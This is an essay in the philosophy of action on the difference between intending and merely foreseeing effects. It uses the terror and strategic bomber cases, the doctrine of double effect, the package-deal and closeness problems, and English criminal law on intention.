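# Intended means and foreseen side effects: the package-deal and closeness problems

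## The difference between intending an effect and foreseeing it

To intend something is to be set on doing it or bringing it about. Actions usually have other effects too, and people usually know about many of them. Someone who lights a stove to warm a room knows that the chimney will smoke and the woodpile will shrink. She intends the warmth and merely expects the smoke. Even if she knew the smoke would bother the neighbors, it would be odd to say that she lit the stove intending to bother them. Philosophers have found it hard to say what this difference is, and two well-known arguments challenge it from opposite sides.

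The standard cases come from the philosopher Michael Bratman's book *Intentions, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), in a passage that The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* quotes at length. Two pilots fight on the same side, and both want to weaken Enemy by dropping bombs. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school, killing the children in it and so terrorizing Enemy's population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant. A school stands next to the plant, and he knows that his bombs will destroy it too and kill the children inside. He has worried a lot about this and has concluded that the loss of the plant to Enemy outweighs it. (Other writers call him the tactical bomber, and many speak of civilians instead of schoolchildren.)

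An agent's *end* is what it acts to achieve, which for both pilots is victory over Enemy. An *intended means* is something the agent brings about, as part of its plan, in order to reach its end. Terror Bomber plans for the bombs to kill the children, the deaths to cause terror, and the terror to weaken Enemy, and he intends every step. A *foreseen side effect* is an effect that the agent expects its action to have but does not act in order to bring about. The usual test, as Delaney (2006) describes it in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, is whether the effect produces the end, or an earlier stage on the way to it, in the agent's plan. The children's deaths meet this test for Terror Bomber but not for Strategic Bomber, since the ruined plant weakens Enemy whether or not anyone dies next door. So Strategic Bomber kills the children knowingly but does not, it seems, intend to kill them. Bratman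 offers this only as what seems to be the commonsense view.

### What separates the two bombers

Both men know that the children will die, so the difference between them does not lie in that knowledge. Philosophers who use the example also stipulate that the numbers and the probabilities are the same. Delaney finds the stipulation about probabilities "pretty bizarre", because Terror Bomber is certain to kill civilians if he carries out his plan of killing civilians. He says only that Strategic Bomber has no realistic way to hit his target without killing people, and believes that he has none. Strategic Bomber has also thought about the deaths as hard as anyone could ask, so the difference is not that he has failed to face the facts.

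Regret doesn't distinguish the two bombers either. Bennett points out in *Morality and Consequences*, his Tanner Lectures of 1980, that neither man needs to want the deaths for their own sake. If they could, Strategic Bomber would destroy the plant and Terror Bomber would lower morale without killing anyone. Both will also be glad to hear that many civilians have died, Terror Bomber because his plan depends on their deaths, and Strategic Bomber because a low death toll would suggest that his bombs had failed to explode or had landed in a field. A Strategic Bomber who hates Enemy may even relish the deaths as a bonus, while a Terror Bomber may be sick with grief over what he thinks the war requires. That Strategic Bomber may well be the worse man, but the deaths are still a side effect of his plan.

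Bennett thinks there is no good sense in which Terror Bomber causes the deaths "directly", as some people say he does. In either raid, any number of events can come between the release of the bombs and the deaths. The raids differ in what the deaths go on to cause. Bennett also warns against confusing the distinction between intending and foreseeing with the one between killing and letting die. Strategic Bomber doesn't intend the deaths, but he drops live bombs on people, and nobody would say that he merely lets them die.

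On the view that Bennett takes over from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), the two men differ in why they act. Which effects a person intends depends on which of his beliefs give his reasons for acting. Terror Bomber flies partly because he believes that children will die, while Strategic Bomber holds the same belief but treats it only as a reason not to fly. To intend an effect in this sense, a person need not pursue it for its own sake, and neither pilot pursues the deaths that way. But foreseeing the effect as inevitable, as both pilots do, is not enough.

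### The doctrine of double effect

Much of the interest in the two bombers comes from the doctrine of double effect, the view that harm an agent brings about as a means or an end is harder to justify than equal harm brought about as a foreseen side effect. The doctrine is usually traced to a passage on self-defense by Thomas Aquinas in the thirteenth century. Augustine had held that a private person may not kill even to save his own life. In the *Summa Theologica* article *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?*, Aquinas answers that one act can have two effects, of which the agent intends only one while the other is "beside the intention", and that moral acts take their character from what the agent intends. A man who fights off an attacker intends to save his own life, and the attacker's death lies beside that intention. Aquinas adds that the defender may not use more force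 than he needs and may not intend to kill. He reserves intentional killing for people with public authority, such as soldiers, who act for the common good.

Whether Aquinas's account already amounts to the modern doctrine depends on what he meant by the Latin verb *intendere*. If it covers only a person's ultimate end, Aquinas forbids killing as a goal but permits it as a means of defense, which is nearly the opposite of that doctrine. Vicente Alonso defended this reading in a 1937 dissertation. In *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949), Mangan replies that Aquinas lets officials "intend" to kill only as a means to the common good, so the verb must cover means as well. The reply is good, though Mangan concedes that the text is not entirely clear. Later theologians applied the idea case by case, including to the deaths of innocents in war. Mangan credits the Jesuit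 Jean-Pierre Gury with the first fully modern treatment of it as a general principle, in an 1850 textbook.

In Mangan's wording, which has become a standard one, a person may perform an action that he foresees will have a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold together:

1. The action is good in itself, or at least morally indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
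3. The bad effect is not the means that produces the good one.
4. The agent has a proportionately serious reason for permitting the bad effect.

Terror Bomber fails on two counts, because he intends the deaths and because any good he does comes about through them. Strategic Bomber may pass, but only if the plant matters enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* stresses that a harm does not become permissible just because the agent did not intend it. In its example, a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine is not justified by having intended only to relieve the pain. Michael Walzer and others also require the agent to look for less harmful alternatives, and to accept some extra risk or give up some benefit to limit the side effects.

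The second and third conditions overlap, and Pruss, in *Plans and their Accomplishment*, thinks that the doctrine should require only that the agent not intend the bad effect. A theory of intention should then establish that whoever intends an end also intends the means, and the doctrine can rely on that result.

Catholic tradition treats the ban on intending an innocent person's death as absolute, so no military gain, however large, would justify Terror Bomber's raid. Many secular philosophers hold a weaker view. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (McMahan 1994) sets out a version in which the presumption against an act that harms innocent people is stronger when the harm is intended than when an otherwise comparable act causes the same harm as an unintended effect. A reason good enough to justify Strategic Bomber's raid might therefore not justify Terror Bomber's, but a better reason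 might override the presumption. The weaker view also fits ordinary moral judgments better, since a surgeon may amputate a leg to save the patient and nobody thinks the worse of her for intending to remove it.

In either form, the doctrine assumes that people can foresee an effect without intending it, and adds that this matters to what they may do. One can accept the psychological claim and reject the moral one. Bratman, whose own interest is in the psychology, remarks that the distinction may not be able to bear so much moral weight. Bennett goes further, agreeing that Terror Bomber intends the deaths and Strategic Bomber does not, but denying that this makes any moral difference. He considers the reply that if you staggered out of the rubble after the raid, Strategic Bomber might rejoice, whereas Terror Bomber would have a reason to drop another bomb on you. Bennett answers that the doctrine's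 defenders want it to hold even when the deaths are certain, so the question of a second bomb never comes up. He adds that Strategic Bomber too will evade air defenses and repair his bombsight to stay on a path that includes your death, as long as that path also leads to the plant. "The moral difference eludes me," he concludes. Whether or not his answer settles the moral question, the psychological difference remains, since the two men would still behave differently if you survived.

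The doctrine of double effect depends on the distinction between intending and foreseeing, but the distinction does not depend on the doctrine. If nobody could rationally foresee an effect, take it seriously and still not intend it, the doctrine would have nothing to apply to. Rozeboom (2015) notes in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation* that opponents could then defeat the doctrine just by saying that it sets a condition no rational person can meet.

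### Two problems that pull in opposite directions

Bratman's *package-deal problem* arises because Strategic Bomber deliberated properly and took the school into account. He compared a future in which the plant is gone and the children are dead with one in which both are still there, and he chose the first. If a clear-headed person who weighs an effect and acts anyway has decided on the whole package, and if a rational person intends what he decides on, then Strategic Bomber intends the deaths. *Contrastive Intentions* (Peet 2023) gives a case outside war. A billionaire pays Ben to pump poisonous gas into a house. Ben discovers that a family is inside. He does not want to kill anyone, but he wants the money, so he begrudgingly keeps pumping. Most people would say that he killed the family intentionally, and Peet agrees. Yet it seems false that he *intended* to kill them, because he does not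 have to work out how to make sure they die, and he would let them live if he could do so and keep pumping. The package-deal argument implies that he intended it all the same. Generalized, it implies that agents intend every side effect they have honestly considered before acting, so it applies most readily to conscientious people.

The *closeness problem* starts from Terror Bomber, who wants Enemy to surrender. Bennett observes that this does not strictly require anyone to die, only that people believe, for long enough to end the war, that the victims are dead. McMahan adds that the plan would have worked just as well if the victims had secretly been in deep shelters until the surrender. So perhaps Terror Bomber intends only that they seem dead, and their actual deaths are a side effect that he regrets as sincerely as Strategic Bomber does. Philippa Foot's trapped cave explorers, who blow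 up a man stuck in the only way out, could likewise say that they meant only to clear the passage. On this way of counting, as Stuchlik (2021) puts the worry in *The Closeness Problem*, there is almost no situation in which an agent must intend harm. The doctrine of double effect would then be, in McMahan's phrase, "limitlessly permissive". Writers have stated the objection in several ways that are not equivalent. Lee argues in *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* that the strongest version may be a dilemma, built from two of them, that Lee thinks nobody has yet solved.

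Both arguments erase the distinction between the two bombers. The package-deal argument implies that Strategic Bomber intends the deaths as Terror Bomber does, so too much counts as intended. The closeness argument implies that neither bomber need intend them, so too little does. The two arguments therefore cannot both be sound. Rozeboom points out that closeness would not be a serious problem for someone who accepted the package deal, because if people intend every effect they have weighed, redescribing a harm cannot show that it was unintended. But accepting the package deal means giving up the distinction that the closeness problem threatens.

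The package-deal and closeness arguments are hard to answer separately, because the natural reply to each makes the other harder to answer. The natural reply to the package-deal argument is that an agent intends only an end and whatever serves it. On this strict view, Strategic Bomber does not intend the children's deaths. But Terror Bomber does not intend his victims' deaths either, because only the appearance of death serves his end. The natural reply to the closeness argument is that whoever intends to blow people up also intends whatever is inseparable from blowing them up. This more generous view needs a limit, because Strategic Bomber knows that he cannot separate the children's deaths from the destruction of the plant. Delaney suggests that when two effects are close enough, a single complex intention covers both, such as an intention to detonate the bombs and kill the civilians. To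 avoid endorsing Bratman's package deal, he then has to restrict the proposal to effects that people feel to be excessively close. He admits that he has no precise standard for that closeness and doubts that anyone has.

A second problem with a broad account of what people intend concerns self-defense, the oldest case in the literature. McMahan imagines a defender who can stop a murderous attacker only by using a flame-thrower at close range. Aquinas's followers want to say that she intends to stop the attacker but not to kill him, though she knows that he will burn to death, and McMahan finds this plausible. But if Terror Bomber intends to kill civilians because killing them is so close to making them look dead, then the defender presumably intends to kill her attacker because killing him is so close to stopping him. Anyone who defends the verdict on Terror Bomber this way may have to give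 up the verdict on self-defense, from which the whole doctrine grew.

Delaney and Alison McIntyre both object that the easy solution, letting the moral verdicts determine what the agent intended, makes the doctrine circular, since what the agent intended was supposed to help explain the verdict. On this approach, which Delaney calls "backsolving", we first decide that the defender acts permissibly and Terror Bomber does not, then count the deaths as unintended or intended to match. Delaney would rather give up some of the verdicts than change the concept of intention to save them, because people had that concept, and used it to explain one another's behavior, before anyone used it in a moral principle.

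## Tests for what an agent intends

Delaney's complaint about backsolving would lose its force if we could establish what people intend without first judging what they do. Several philosophers have proposed tests of intention that are meant to do this. The tests give the same results for the two bombers in the standard version of the case, but different results for ordinary actions such as shooting a basketball.

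### What an intention does in a plan

Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, starts from the fact that people plan. They settle in advance what they will do later and fit their other activities around it. He treats an intention as part of such a plan, so we can recognize it by its role in someone's thinking and behavior. His example is a runner who intends to run a marathon and knows that he will wear down his sneakers. He also intends to be at the track by nine that morning, since he has to be there to run.

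The first mark of an intention is that the agent has to work out how to carry it out. A runner who intends to reach the track by nine has to work out how to get there, but he never asks himself how to wear down his sneakers, though he expects the race to do so. The second mark is that an intention rules out options that would defeat it. A person may *want* both to play basketball today and to finish a paper today while knowing that he can't do both, but it would be irrational to *intend* both. Bratman's requirement of strong consistency is that it should be possible to carry out all of one's intentions together if one's beliefs are true. The third mark is that the agent adjusts what he does to achieve what he intends. On the morning of the race, the runner relies on his beliefs about where the track is and corrects his route if he goes wrong, but he doesn't check his sneakers and run harder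 if they are holding up too well.

Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, including when the school is full and which bombs will bring down its roof. Strategic Bomber has the same sort of questions about the plant and none about the school. For the second mark, Bratman's 1987 book adds a possible troop movement that would bring some military advantage but also alarm Enemy into evacuating the children. Terror Bomber can't order the movement without giving up his plan, but Strategic Bomber can, and has an extra reason to. If Enemy evacuates the school anyway and both pilots hear of it in the air, Terror Bomber must find another target or turn back, while Strategic Bomber is relieved and flies on.

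The second mark must be applied carefully, because beliefs also rule out options. Strategic Bomber cannot sensibly plan both to bomb the plant tonight and to visit the children at the school tomorrow. These plans conflict because he expects the bombing to kill the children, and he would be glad to be wrong. An option that would save the children and still let him destroy the plant is consistent with his plan but not with Terror Bomber's, which includes killing the children.

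The tracking test also needs a qualification, which Bratman gives in a footnote. The runner might judge how far he has gone by how worn his sneakers are, and so guide his running by their condition without intending to wear them down. Similarly, Strategic Bomber might watch the school for signs that his bombs are landing near the plant. Someone can therefore track an effect without intending it, and Bratman claims only that a lack of tracking indicates a lack of intention.

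### Would the action have failed?

A simpler test comes from the philosophy of criminal law. In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* (1990), Duff proposes asking whether the action will have failed, at least in part, if the expected effect does not occur. If so, the agent intended the effect, and if not, it was a side effect.

Duff applies this *test of failure* to Mrs. Hyam, who poured petrol through the letterbox of Mrs. Booth's house and set it alight to frighten her into leaving town. The fire killed two of Mrs. Booth's daughters. Mrs. Hyam's action would have failed if the house had not caught fire or if Mrs. Booth had not been frightened, but not if everyone had got out unharmed. So Duff concludes that she intended the fire and the fright but not the deaths, although she foresaw death or injury as likely. The test also protects people with better motives. A doctor may know that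 prescribing contraceptives to a fifteen-year-old girl to protect her health makes unlawful intercourse easier. The legal scholar J. C. Smith argued that such a doctor does intend to assist the offense and needs a defense of necessity. But the doctor won't think the prescription failed if the girl never has intercourse.

The test has difficulty with means. Suppose I write to Pat pretending to be a poor widow, and Pat sees through the letter but sends me money anyway. The test then seems to imply, absurdly, that I never intended to deceive her, because I got what I wanted and so my action did not fail. Duff answers that we must apply the test in light of what the agent believes when he acts. When I posted the letter, I thought Pat would send nothing unless she believed it, so I expected the plan to fail without the deception. With this repair, the test fits the view that we intend our means.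 It also gives the usual verdict on Terror Bomber, provided he believes that only real deaths will cause the terror he needs. The closeness problem starts with doubts about that condition.

The test already relies on a notion of intention, since what counts as failure depends on what the agent was trying to do. Duff says so himself, and one of his examples shows why this matters. A teacher gives Pat's essay the failing grade it deserves. Pat has annoyed him all term, and he is pleased to think that the grade will hurt. If Pat just shrugs, the teacher will be disappointed, but it is unclear whether his action has partly failed or he has only missed out on a bonus, and he may not be honest with himself about which. Here it helps to go back to what he would do. A teacher who was out to hurt Pat would have looked for a more wounding comment to write beside the grade, and would have been tempted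 to fail a better essay.

### Anscombe's question

Duff also draws on Anscombe's idea that intentional actions are those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the agent's reasons. If you ask me why I squashed your cake and I say that I didn't see it on the chair, or that Jane pushed me, I have explained what happened but refused the question in that sense. But someone who says they ate a sweet or took one route home instead of another "for no particular reason" accepts the question and answers that they had no further reason.

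If asked why he is killing the children, Terror Bomber can reply, "To terrorize the population." It is less clear what Strategic Bomber should say. He can't plead ignorance or accident, and he has no purpose to offer for the deaths. He will probably say that he was bombing the plant and couldn't avoid killing them. Anscombe discusses a similar case in *Intention*. A man pumps water into a house, knowing that it is poisoned, and says that he doesn't care about that because he just wants his pay for doing the usual job. She holds that he does not intentionally supply the house with poison. Most people would say the opposite about Ben, who keeps pumping gas into an occupied house for money.

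Someone who asks "Why did you do that?" may be asking for a purpose or demanding a justification. Strategic Bomber owes us a justification for the deaths even though they served no purpose of his. The question therefore separates the two pilots only if it is limited to purposes, since both of them owe a justification.

### Cases on which the tests disagree

A basketball player intends to take a jump shot. He knows that he has to stop on his left foot to do it, but he has practiced so long that he doesn't plan at that level of detail. Bratman thinks that the player need not intend to stop on his left foot. By the test of failure he does intend it, since he believes that the shot will go wrong if he doesn't stop on that foot. Anscombe's question gives the same result, because he can explain that he stopped on that foot in order to shoot. This disagreement matters for the closeness problem,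 since some of the proposed answers depend on whether a person who intends a whole intends the parts he knows it must have.

Unplanned actions cause the reverse problem. If someone throws you a ball without warning, you may catch it before you have planned anything. You catch it intentionally, and if you drop it you have failed. But Bratman doubts that you had an intention in his sense, though he leaves the question open. Duff is sure that he has an intention in a similar case, when he sees an old man drop his shopping and picks it up without deliberating. Their disagreement is not surprising, because Duff treats intended action as the basic notion and thinks we should explain plans and decisions in terms of it, whereas Bratman starts with plans for the future and works toward the present.

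Cases where an agent has two reasons are harder still. Suppose you return a lost wallet to get the reward, but would also have returned it without one because you think people should have their property back. If you learn there is no reward, you still return the wallet. Duff handles this by describing the intention more fully, as an intention to get the reward *or* to return the property.

In *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, Di Nucci describes a version of the two bombers case in which both pilots believe that destroying the plant and killing the children would each weaken Enemy, and both know they cannot do one without the other. They want the same thing and have the same beliefs about how to get it, so Di Nucci asks, "Where does the difference in intention come from?" He argues that if Terror Bomber sets out to kill children when he thinks destroying munitions would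 do just as well, this choice explains why he acts worse, and we don't need the doctrine of double effect to explain it.

Whatever we make of the moral argument, the psychological question of what each pilot intends has an answer in most versions of the case. Two pilots can share beliefs and aims but settle on different plans. One may time the raid for school hours and the other for the night shift at the plant. But we can make them more and more alike until both would make the same choices about timing, bombs and targets, whatever they learned about the children. Bratman's marks of intention then no longer distinguish them, and anyone who insists that one of them still intends the deaths needs to explain what the difference is.

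### Doing something intentionally without intending it

If I start my car intentionally, it is natural to think that I must intend to start it. Bratman calls the general claim, that a person does something intentionally only if he intends to do it, the *Simple View*. It challenges the usual verdict that Strategic Bomber does not intend to kill the children. In the 1987 passage that Di Nucci quotes, Bratman says that he does not deny that Strategic Bomber kills the children intentionally. If Strategic Bomber kills them intentionally and the Simple View is true, then he intends to kill them, whatever the marks indicate.

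In Bratman's argument against the Simple View, an ambidextrous player plays two video games at once, guiding a missile toward a target in each. Both games are hard, and he doubts that he will hit either target. He also knows that he cannot hit both, because the games are linked and will shut down if both targets are about to be hit. Hitting either one earns a reward, so he sensibly tries for each. Suppose he hits target 1, by skill and in just the way he was trying to.

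He seems to have hit target 1 intentionally, so on the Simple View he intended to hit it. He was trying just as hard, and in the same way, to hit target 2, so he must have intended to hit that too. But he knew he couldn't hit both, so having both intentions would violate strong consistency and make him irrational. He isn't irrational, so he had neither intention. He therefore hit target 1 intentionally without intending to hit it.

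A defender of the Simple View could say that the player's only intentional act was hitting *one of the two targets*, which he did consistently intend. Bratman replies that this description suits a marksman who fires a single shot at two targets close together, but the player aims at target 1 separately, corrects his aim by watching it, and stops when he sees that he has hit it. Alternatively, the defender could say that the inconsistent intentions are reasonable here because they are the best way to get the reward. Bratman answers that the player only has to *try* to hit each target, and can intend to try without intending to succeed. Anyone who thinks that trying to hit a target amounts to intending to hit it will resist this step. Bratman defends it by arguing that an intention guides what we are doing now and also constrains our other plans. The player's attitude toward target 1 does not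 constrain his plans for target 2 as an intention to hit target 1 would.

Bratman does not rely on another argument against the Simple View. Some philosophers hold that nobody intends to do something without believing that he will do it. If they are right, Donald Davidson's example of a typist refutes the Simple View, since the typist doubts that he can make ten legible carbon copies but tries hard and makes them intentionally. But Bratman thinks that people can intend things without this confidence. A man may intend to stop at the bookstore on his way home while knowing that he is absent-minded on his bike and may well ride past it.

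Bratman replaces the Simple View with the claim that whoever acts intentionally intends *something*, though not necessarily the thing he does intentionally. He says that an action is in the *motivational potential* of my intention if, given my desires and beliefs, I could perform it intentionally in the course of carrying out the intention. For example, hitting target 1 is in the motivational potential of the player's intention to try. The runner's case extends the idea to side effects. If his sneakers are a family heirloom and he notices while running that he is ruining them, he wears them down intentionally but still intends only to run the race.

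Bratman concedes that the notion marks the gap without explaining it, and that a full theory would replace it with exact conditions. Duff proposes such conditions, on which a person intentionally brings about the effects he intends and any foreseen effects that gave him a reason *not* to act. If you cross a snow-covered lawn to reach the other side, it is odd to say that you marked the snow intentionally, but not if somebody wanted the snow left smooth, because you then have to answer for spoiling it. Others explain the oddity by the rules of conversation, and say that you always mark the snow intentionally but there is usually no point in mentioning it. Duff thinks the difference lies in the meaning of "intentional", since to call an action intentional is to hold someone responsible for it.

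On this account, Strategic Bomber kills the children intentionally, because their deaths were a reason against the raid and he went ahead. But the explanation is somewhat uncomfortable, since it ties "intend" and "intentionally" to different concerns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Anscombe's warning that when we feel tempted to give such a word several senses, we probably don't understand the concept yet. Bratman can reply that he posits only one state of mind. Calling an action intentional relates it to that state, and the relation is complicated because we use the word "intentional" both to explain what people do and to decide whom to hold responsible.

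### The broad view

Many writers would rather say that Strategic Bomber intends the deaths. On the *broad view of intention*, effects that the agent foresees as certain, or nearly so, count as intended. Henry Sidgwick went further in *The Methods of Ethics*. Bratman quotes his proposal that intention should cover "all the consequences of an act that are foreseen as certain or probable". Sidgwick argued that we cannot escape responsibility for bad consequences we foresaw by pleading that we did not desire them.

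Jeremy Bentham had already distinguished two kinds of intention. As Duff quotes him, a consequence is *directly* intentional if the prospect of producing it was one of the causes that led the person to act. It is *obliquely* intentional if he had it in view and thought it likely, but the prospect of it did not move him. Terror Bomber directly intends the deaths and Strategic Bomber obliquely intends them. Bentham recognizes this difference but uses one word for both because he sees no important moral difference between the two kinds of intention.

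There is a good case for treating results that an agent is certain of as if he intended them. In 1867 a bomb meant to help Irish prisoners escape from a London jail killed twelve people living nearby, and a court convicted a man named Barrett of murder. Duff asks us to suppose that Barrett was certain the bomb would kill. He would then have had as much control over the deaths as over the hole in the prison wall, since he could have prevented both by not lighting the fuse. People who say "I didn't intend to kill anyone" usually mean that the death was an accident or that they didn't know it would happen, and Barrett could have claimed neither. It also wouldn't have mattered to the people in the houses that their deaths weren't part of his plan. Finally, a court can establish what a defendant knew more easily than which of several known results he was acting for.

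Much of this concerns how far we should hold Barrett responsible, and someone can agree with all of it and still think that he did not intend the deaths. Sidgwick's remark about pleas also concerns responsibility. His inclusion of *probable* consequences is also hard to accept, because it implies that a surgeon who attempts a desperate operation, thinking that the patient will probably die on the table, intends the patient's death. Limiting the broad view to effects the agent is certain will follow avoids this result, but then we need to know why certainty should change what someone intends when it need not change anything in his plan.

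According to Roderick Chisholm's *principle of the diffusiveness of intention*, which Duff quotes, if a rational person acts with the intention of bringing about one state of affairs, and believes that in doing so he will also bring about another, then he acts with the intention of bringing about both together. If a hunter fires at a stag knowing that the shot will also kill the king, then by this principle he intends the combined result, that the stag dies and the king dies. Chisholm says that the king's death is at least part of what the hunter intends, but he does not conclude that the hunter intends it taken by itself.

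Joseph Boyle and Thomas Sullivan replied in 1977 with the counterexample of a man who stutters. He wants to speak and knows that he will stutter if he does. Chisholm's principle implies that he intends to speak and stutter. But he may be doing everything he can to speak smoothly, and if for once he succeeded, he would have carried out his intention completely. Both Bratman's marks and the test of failure support Boyle and Sullivan. A defender of Chisholm can insist that the man does intend the combination, in a sense that doesn't require him to try to stutter. That saves the principle by making "intends the combination" mean little more than "intends the first part and expects the second".

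Duff thinks that Chisholm was nearly right but chose the wrong conjunction. The hunter intends to kill the stag *despite* the fact that he will kill the king. "Despite" conveys that he knew the king would die and had reason to avoid it, without making the death one of his aims. Saying that he intends to kill the stag *and* the king would suggest that he is firing partly to kill the king.

### Virtually certain results in English law

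English judges have changed their position on how foresight bears on intention. In Mrs. Hyam's case the House of Lords upheld a murder conviction that rested on her knowing that death or serious injury was highly probable. In *Moloney* (1985) it moved away from probability, and Lord Bridge gave the example of a man who boards a plane that he knows is bound for Manchester. The man only wants to escape from London, but Lord Bridge thought that he clearly intends to go to Manchester. Duff disagrees. On Duff's view, the man intends to go there as a means if he chose that plane because Manchester was his best escape route, but not if he took the first plane available, because then he won't think that his escape has failed if the plane lands at Luton.

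The leading decision is now *R v Woollin* (1998). Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son, who hit a hard surface and died of a fractured skull. The prosecution did not claim that he wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict him of murder if he had realized there was a *substantial risk* of serious injury. The House of Lords held that this test was too broad and replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter. Where the defendant may not have been aiming at death or serious injury, the jury may find that he intended it only if it is sure that death or serious injury was a virtually certain result of his actions, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that he knew this.

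Lawyers still argue about whether this rule defines intention or only concerns the evidence for it. Lord Steyn, who gave the main judgment, wrote that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result", which reads like a definition and would put the broad view into the law of murder. But under the direction he approved, juries may not find intention unless both conditions hold, and they are not required to find it whenever both do. In *Matthews and Alleyne* (2003) the Court of Appeal treated the rule as one about evidence, while remarking that the two readings differ little in practice.

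The evidential reading is puzzling if intention means what it means for Bratman. A jury could fully believe Strategic Bomber's account of his plan, including his certainty that the children would die. That certainty would then be no evidence that he was aiming at their deaths, because Strategic Bomber and Terror Bomber are equally certain. If the jury still "found" intention, it would be deciding that a man who kills with that knowledge deserves to be called a murderer, not inferring a hidden purpose from what he knew. So on either reading the rule mainly assigns responsibility, and it gives little support to the broad view as an account of anyone's state of mind. Lord Steyn added that "intent" need not have the same meaning throughout the criminal law. That fits Duff's view that courts must decide, for each crime, whether the defendant need only have brought about the harm intentionally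 or must have acted in order to bring it about.

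## The package-deal argument, and whether we choose whole outcomes

The package-deal argument agrees with the broad view that Strategic Bomber intends the children's deaths, but it doesn't assume that people intend whatever they foresee. It starts from what it takes to make a decision rationally. Bratman sets it out in chapter 10 of his 1987 book, and Rozeboom restates it as a puzzle about three claims that all seem true but cannot all be true together:

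1. *Rational side effects*: a fully rational agent can foresee an important side effect of its action without intending it.
2. *Holistic decision*: if an agent considers an important side effect while deliberating about an action, and decides on the action anyway, then a rational agent also decides to bring about the side effect.
3. *Decision-to-intention*: a rational agent intends whatever it decides to do.

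The conflict appears when we apply the claims to Strategic Bomber:

1. Strategic Bomber is rational. He knows that bombing the plant will kill the children, and he takes this seriously while deliberating.
2. He decides to bomb the plant.
3. So he decides to kill the children (from 1 and 2, by holistic decision).
4. So he intends to kill the children (from 3, by decision-to-intention).
5. But he is rational and does not intend to kill the children (the commonsense view, which is an instance of rational side effects).

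Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other. Steps 1 and 2 only repeat what Bratman builds into the example, so avoiding the contradiction requires giving up one of the three claims. People who hold the broad view give up rational side effects and accept that Strategic Bomber intends the deaths. Bratman and Rozeboom give up decision-to-intention, though *Contrastive Intentions* lists a dozen philosophers who think that deciding to do something simply is forming an intention to do it. Gilbert Harman and Stewart Goetz give up holistic decision.

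The argument also applies to trivial harms. In *Moore on Intention and Volition*, Bratman borrows an example from Harman in which you park your car in a tight spot, fully aware that doing so will scratch mine. He says you need not intend the scratch, since you need not be disposed to make sure it happens. But if you thought about the scratch before you parked, the package-deal argument implies that you intended it.

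The argument covers only effects that the agent has considered. If Strategic Bomber knows that his engines will wake a village but gives it no thought, holistic decision does not apply. Harman discussed a stronger version of the principle, which also requires rational agents to consider every potentially significant side effect of every option. Harman, Bratman and Rozeboom all reject that requirement. But an agent who has not considered every effect may still have to include in her decision the ones she did consider.

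### Adding up the costs

Bratman holds that holistic decision requires only clear-headedness and intellectual honesty. In a passage that *Contrastive Intentions* quotes, he reasons that once I seriously consider an effect of an action, I am deliberating about a complex scenario that includes both, not just about whether to perform the action. So if I am honest with myself, I should reach a conclusion about the whole scenario. Strategic Bomber asked himself whether to choose a future without the plant and without the children. If he then says he has decided to destroy the plant but has decided nothing about the children, he is answering an easier question than the one he asked.

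Bratman also argues that choosing between whole scenarios protects us from a mistake he calls *Divide and Ignore*. Someone who makes this mistake notices each cost of an option, sets it aside, and never considers how the costs bear on the option together. Suppose a woman has to choose between two job offers, and we can put numbers on what matters to her:

| | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | +10 | +5 |
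| Commute | −4 | −1 |
| Weekend work | −4 | 0 |
| New school for her daughter | −4 | 0 |
| Total | −2 | +4 |

Job A is 5 points better on pay. She thinks first about the commute, which is 3 points worse, and decides that avoiding it isn't worth giving up the extra pay. She reasons the same way about the weekend work and then about the school, each 4 points worse. No single drawback is as large as the gain in pay, so she takes Job A. But the drawbacks add up to 11 points, so Job B is better by 6. Although she knew every number in the table, she mistakenly counted the same 5 points of pay three times, once against each drawback.

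A rational agent therefore has to compare whole outcomes, but may not have to *decide on* them. If the woman adds up the columns and sees that Job B is better overall, she has avoided Divide and Ignore, whether she then decides on "Job B with its commute" or just on "Job B". Rozeboom makes this objection, and reports that Bratman acknowledges more than one way to avoid the mistake. It would be enough to *believe* that an option comes with all its drawbacks and to choose in light of that belief.

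### Being settled on the costs

Rozeboom therefore offers another reason why the decision itself should include the costs, which is that the purpose of deliberating is to settle what to do. His example is a father who realizes that he can't both pick up his child from school and get to a job interview. After deliberating, he decides to go to the interview, but the choice makes him so uncomfortable that he never decides *not* to pick up the child and only predicts that he won't. Even if he Added up the costs of each option correctly, and so avoided Divide and Ignore, Rozeboom thinks his decision is still defective because it leaves him partly unsettled about whether to pick up his child.

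The general argument begins with why we are unsettled while we deliberate. We hold back from each option because we are not yet willing to accept all its drawbacks, including losing the attractions of the other options. To settle the matter, a decision must make us willing to accept the drawbacks of the option we choose. Rozeboom calls this attitude "deliberate toleration", a term from the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda.

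Rozeboom then argues that believing we will bear a cost isn't enough to make us willing to bear it. Suppose you discover a serious cost of your plan after deciding on it. The discovery may reasonably unsettle you and make you reconsider. But discovering the cost is just coming to believe that your action will have it. If that belief were enough to make you willing to bear the cost, the discovery would never unsettle you. He concludes that a decision that fully settles the matter must be, in part, a decision to bear the costs.

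Other kinds of reasoning don't seem to work this way. A juror may weigh a defendant's alibi carefully before concluding that he is guilty, but the alibi is no part of her conclusion. Rozeboom considers this comparison between practical and theoretical reasoning, and replies that someone deciding what to do generally has to overcome a reluctance to put up with the costs, while a juror generally doesn't have to do this to reach a belief. Rozeboom thinks this is why practical conclusions have to include the costs.

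He extends the argument to side effects that the agent welcomes by drawing on Barbara Herman's interpretation of Kant. On that interpretation, the principle a rational person acts on includes everything she thinks makes the action worth choosing. A reader who doubts this can limit holistic decision to costs, as Rozeboom allows. The puzzle about Strategic Bomber remains, because the children's deaths are the main cost of his raid.

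### Two ways of leaving side effects out

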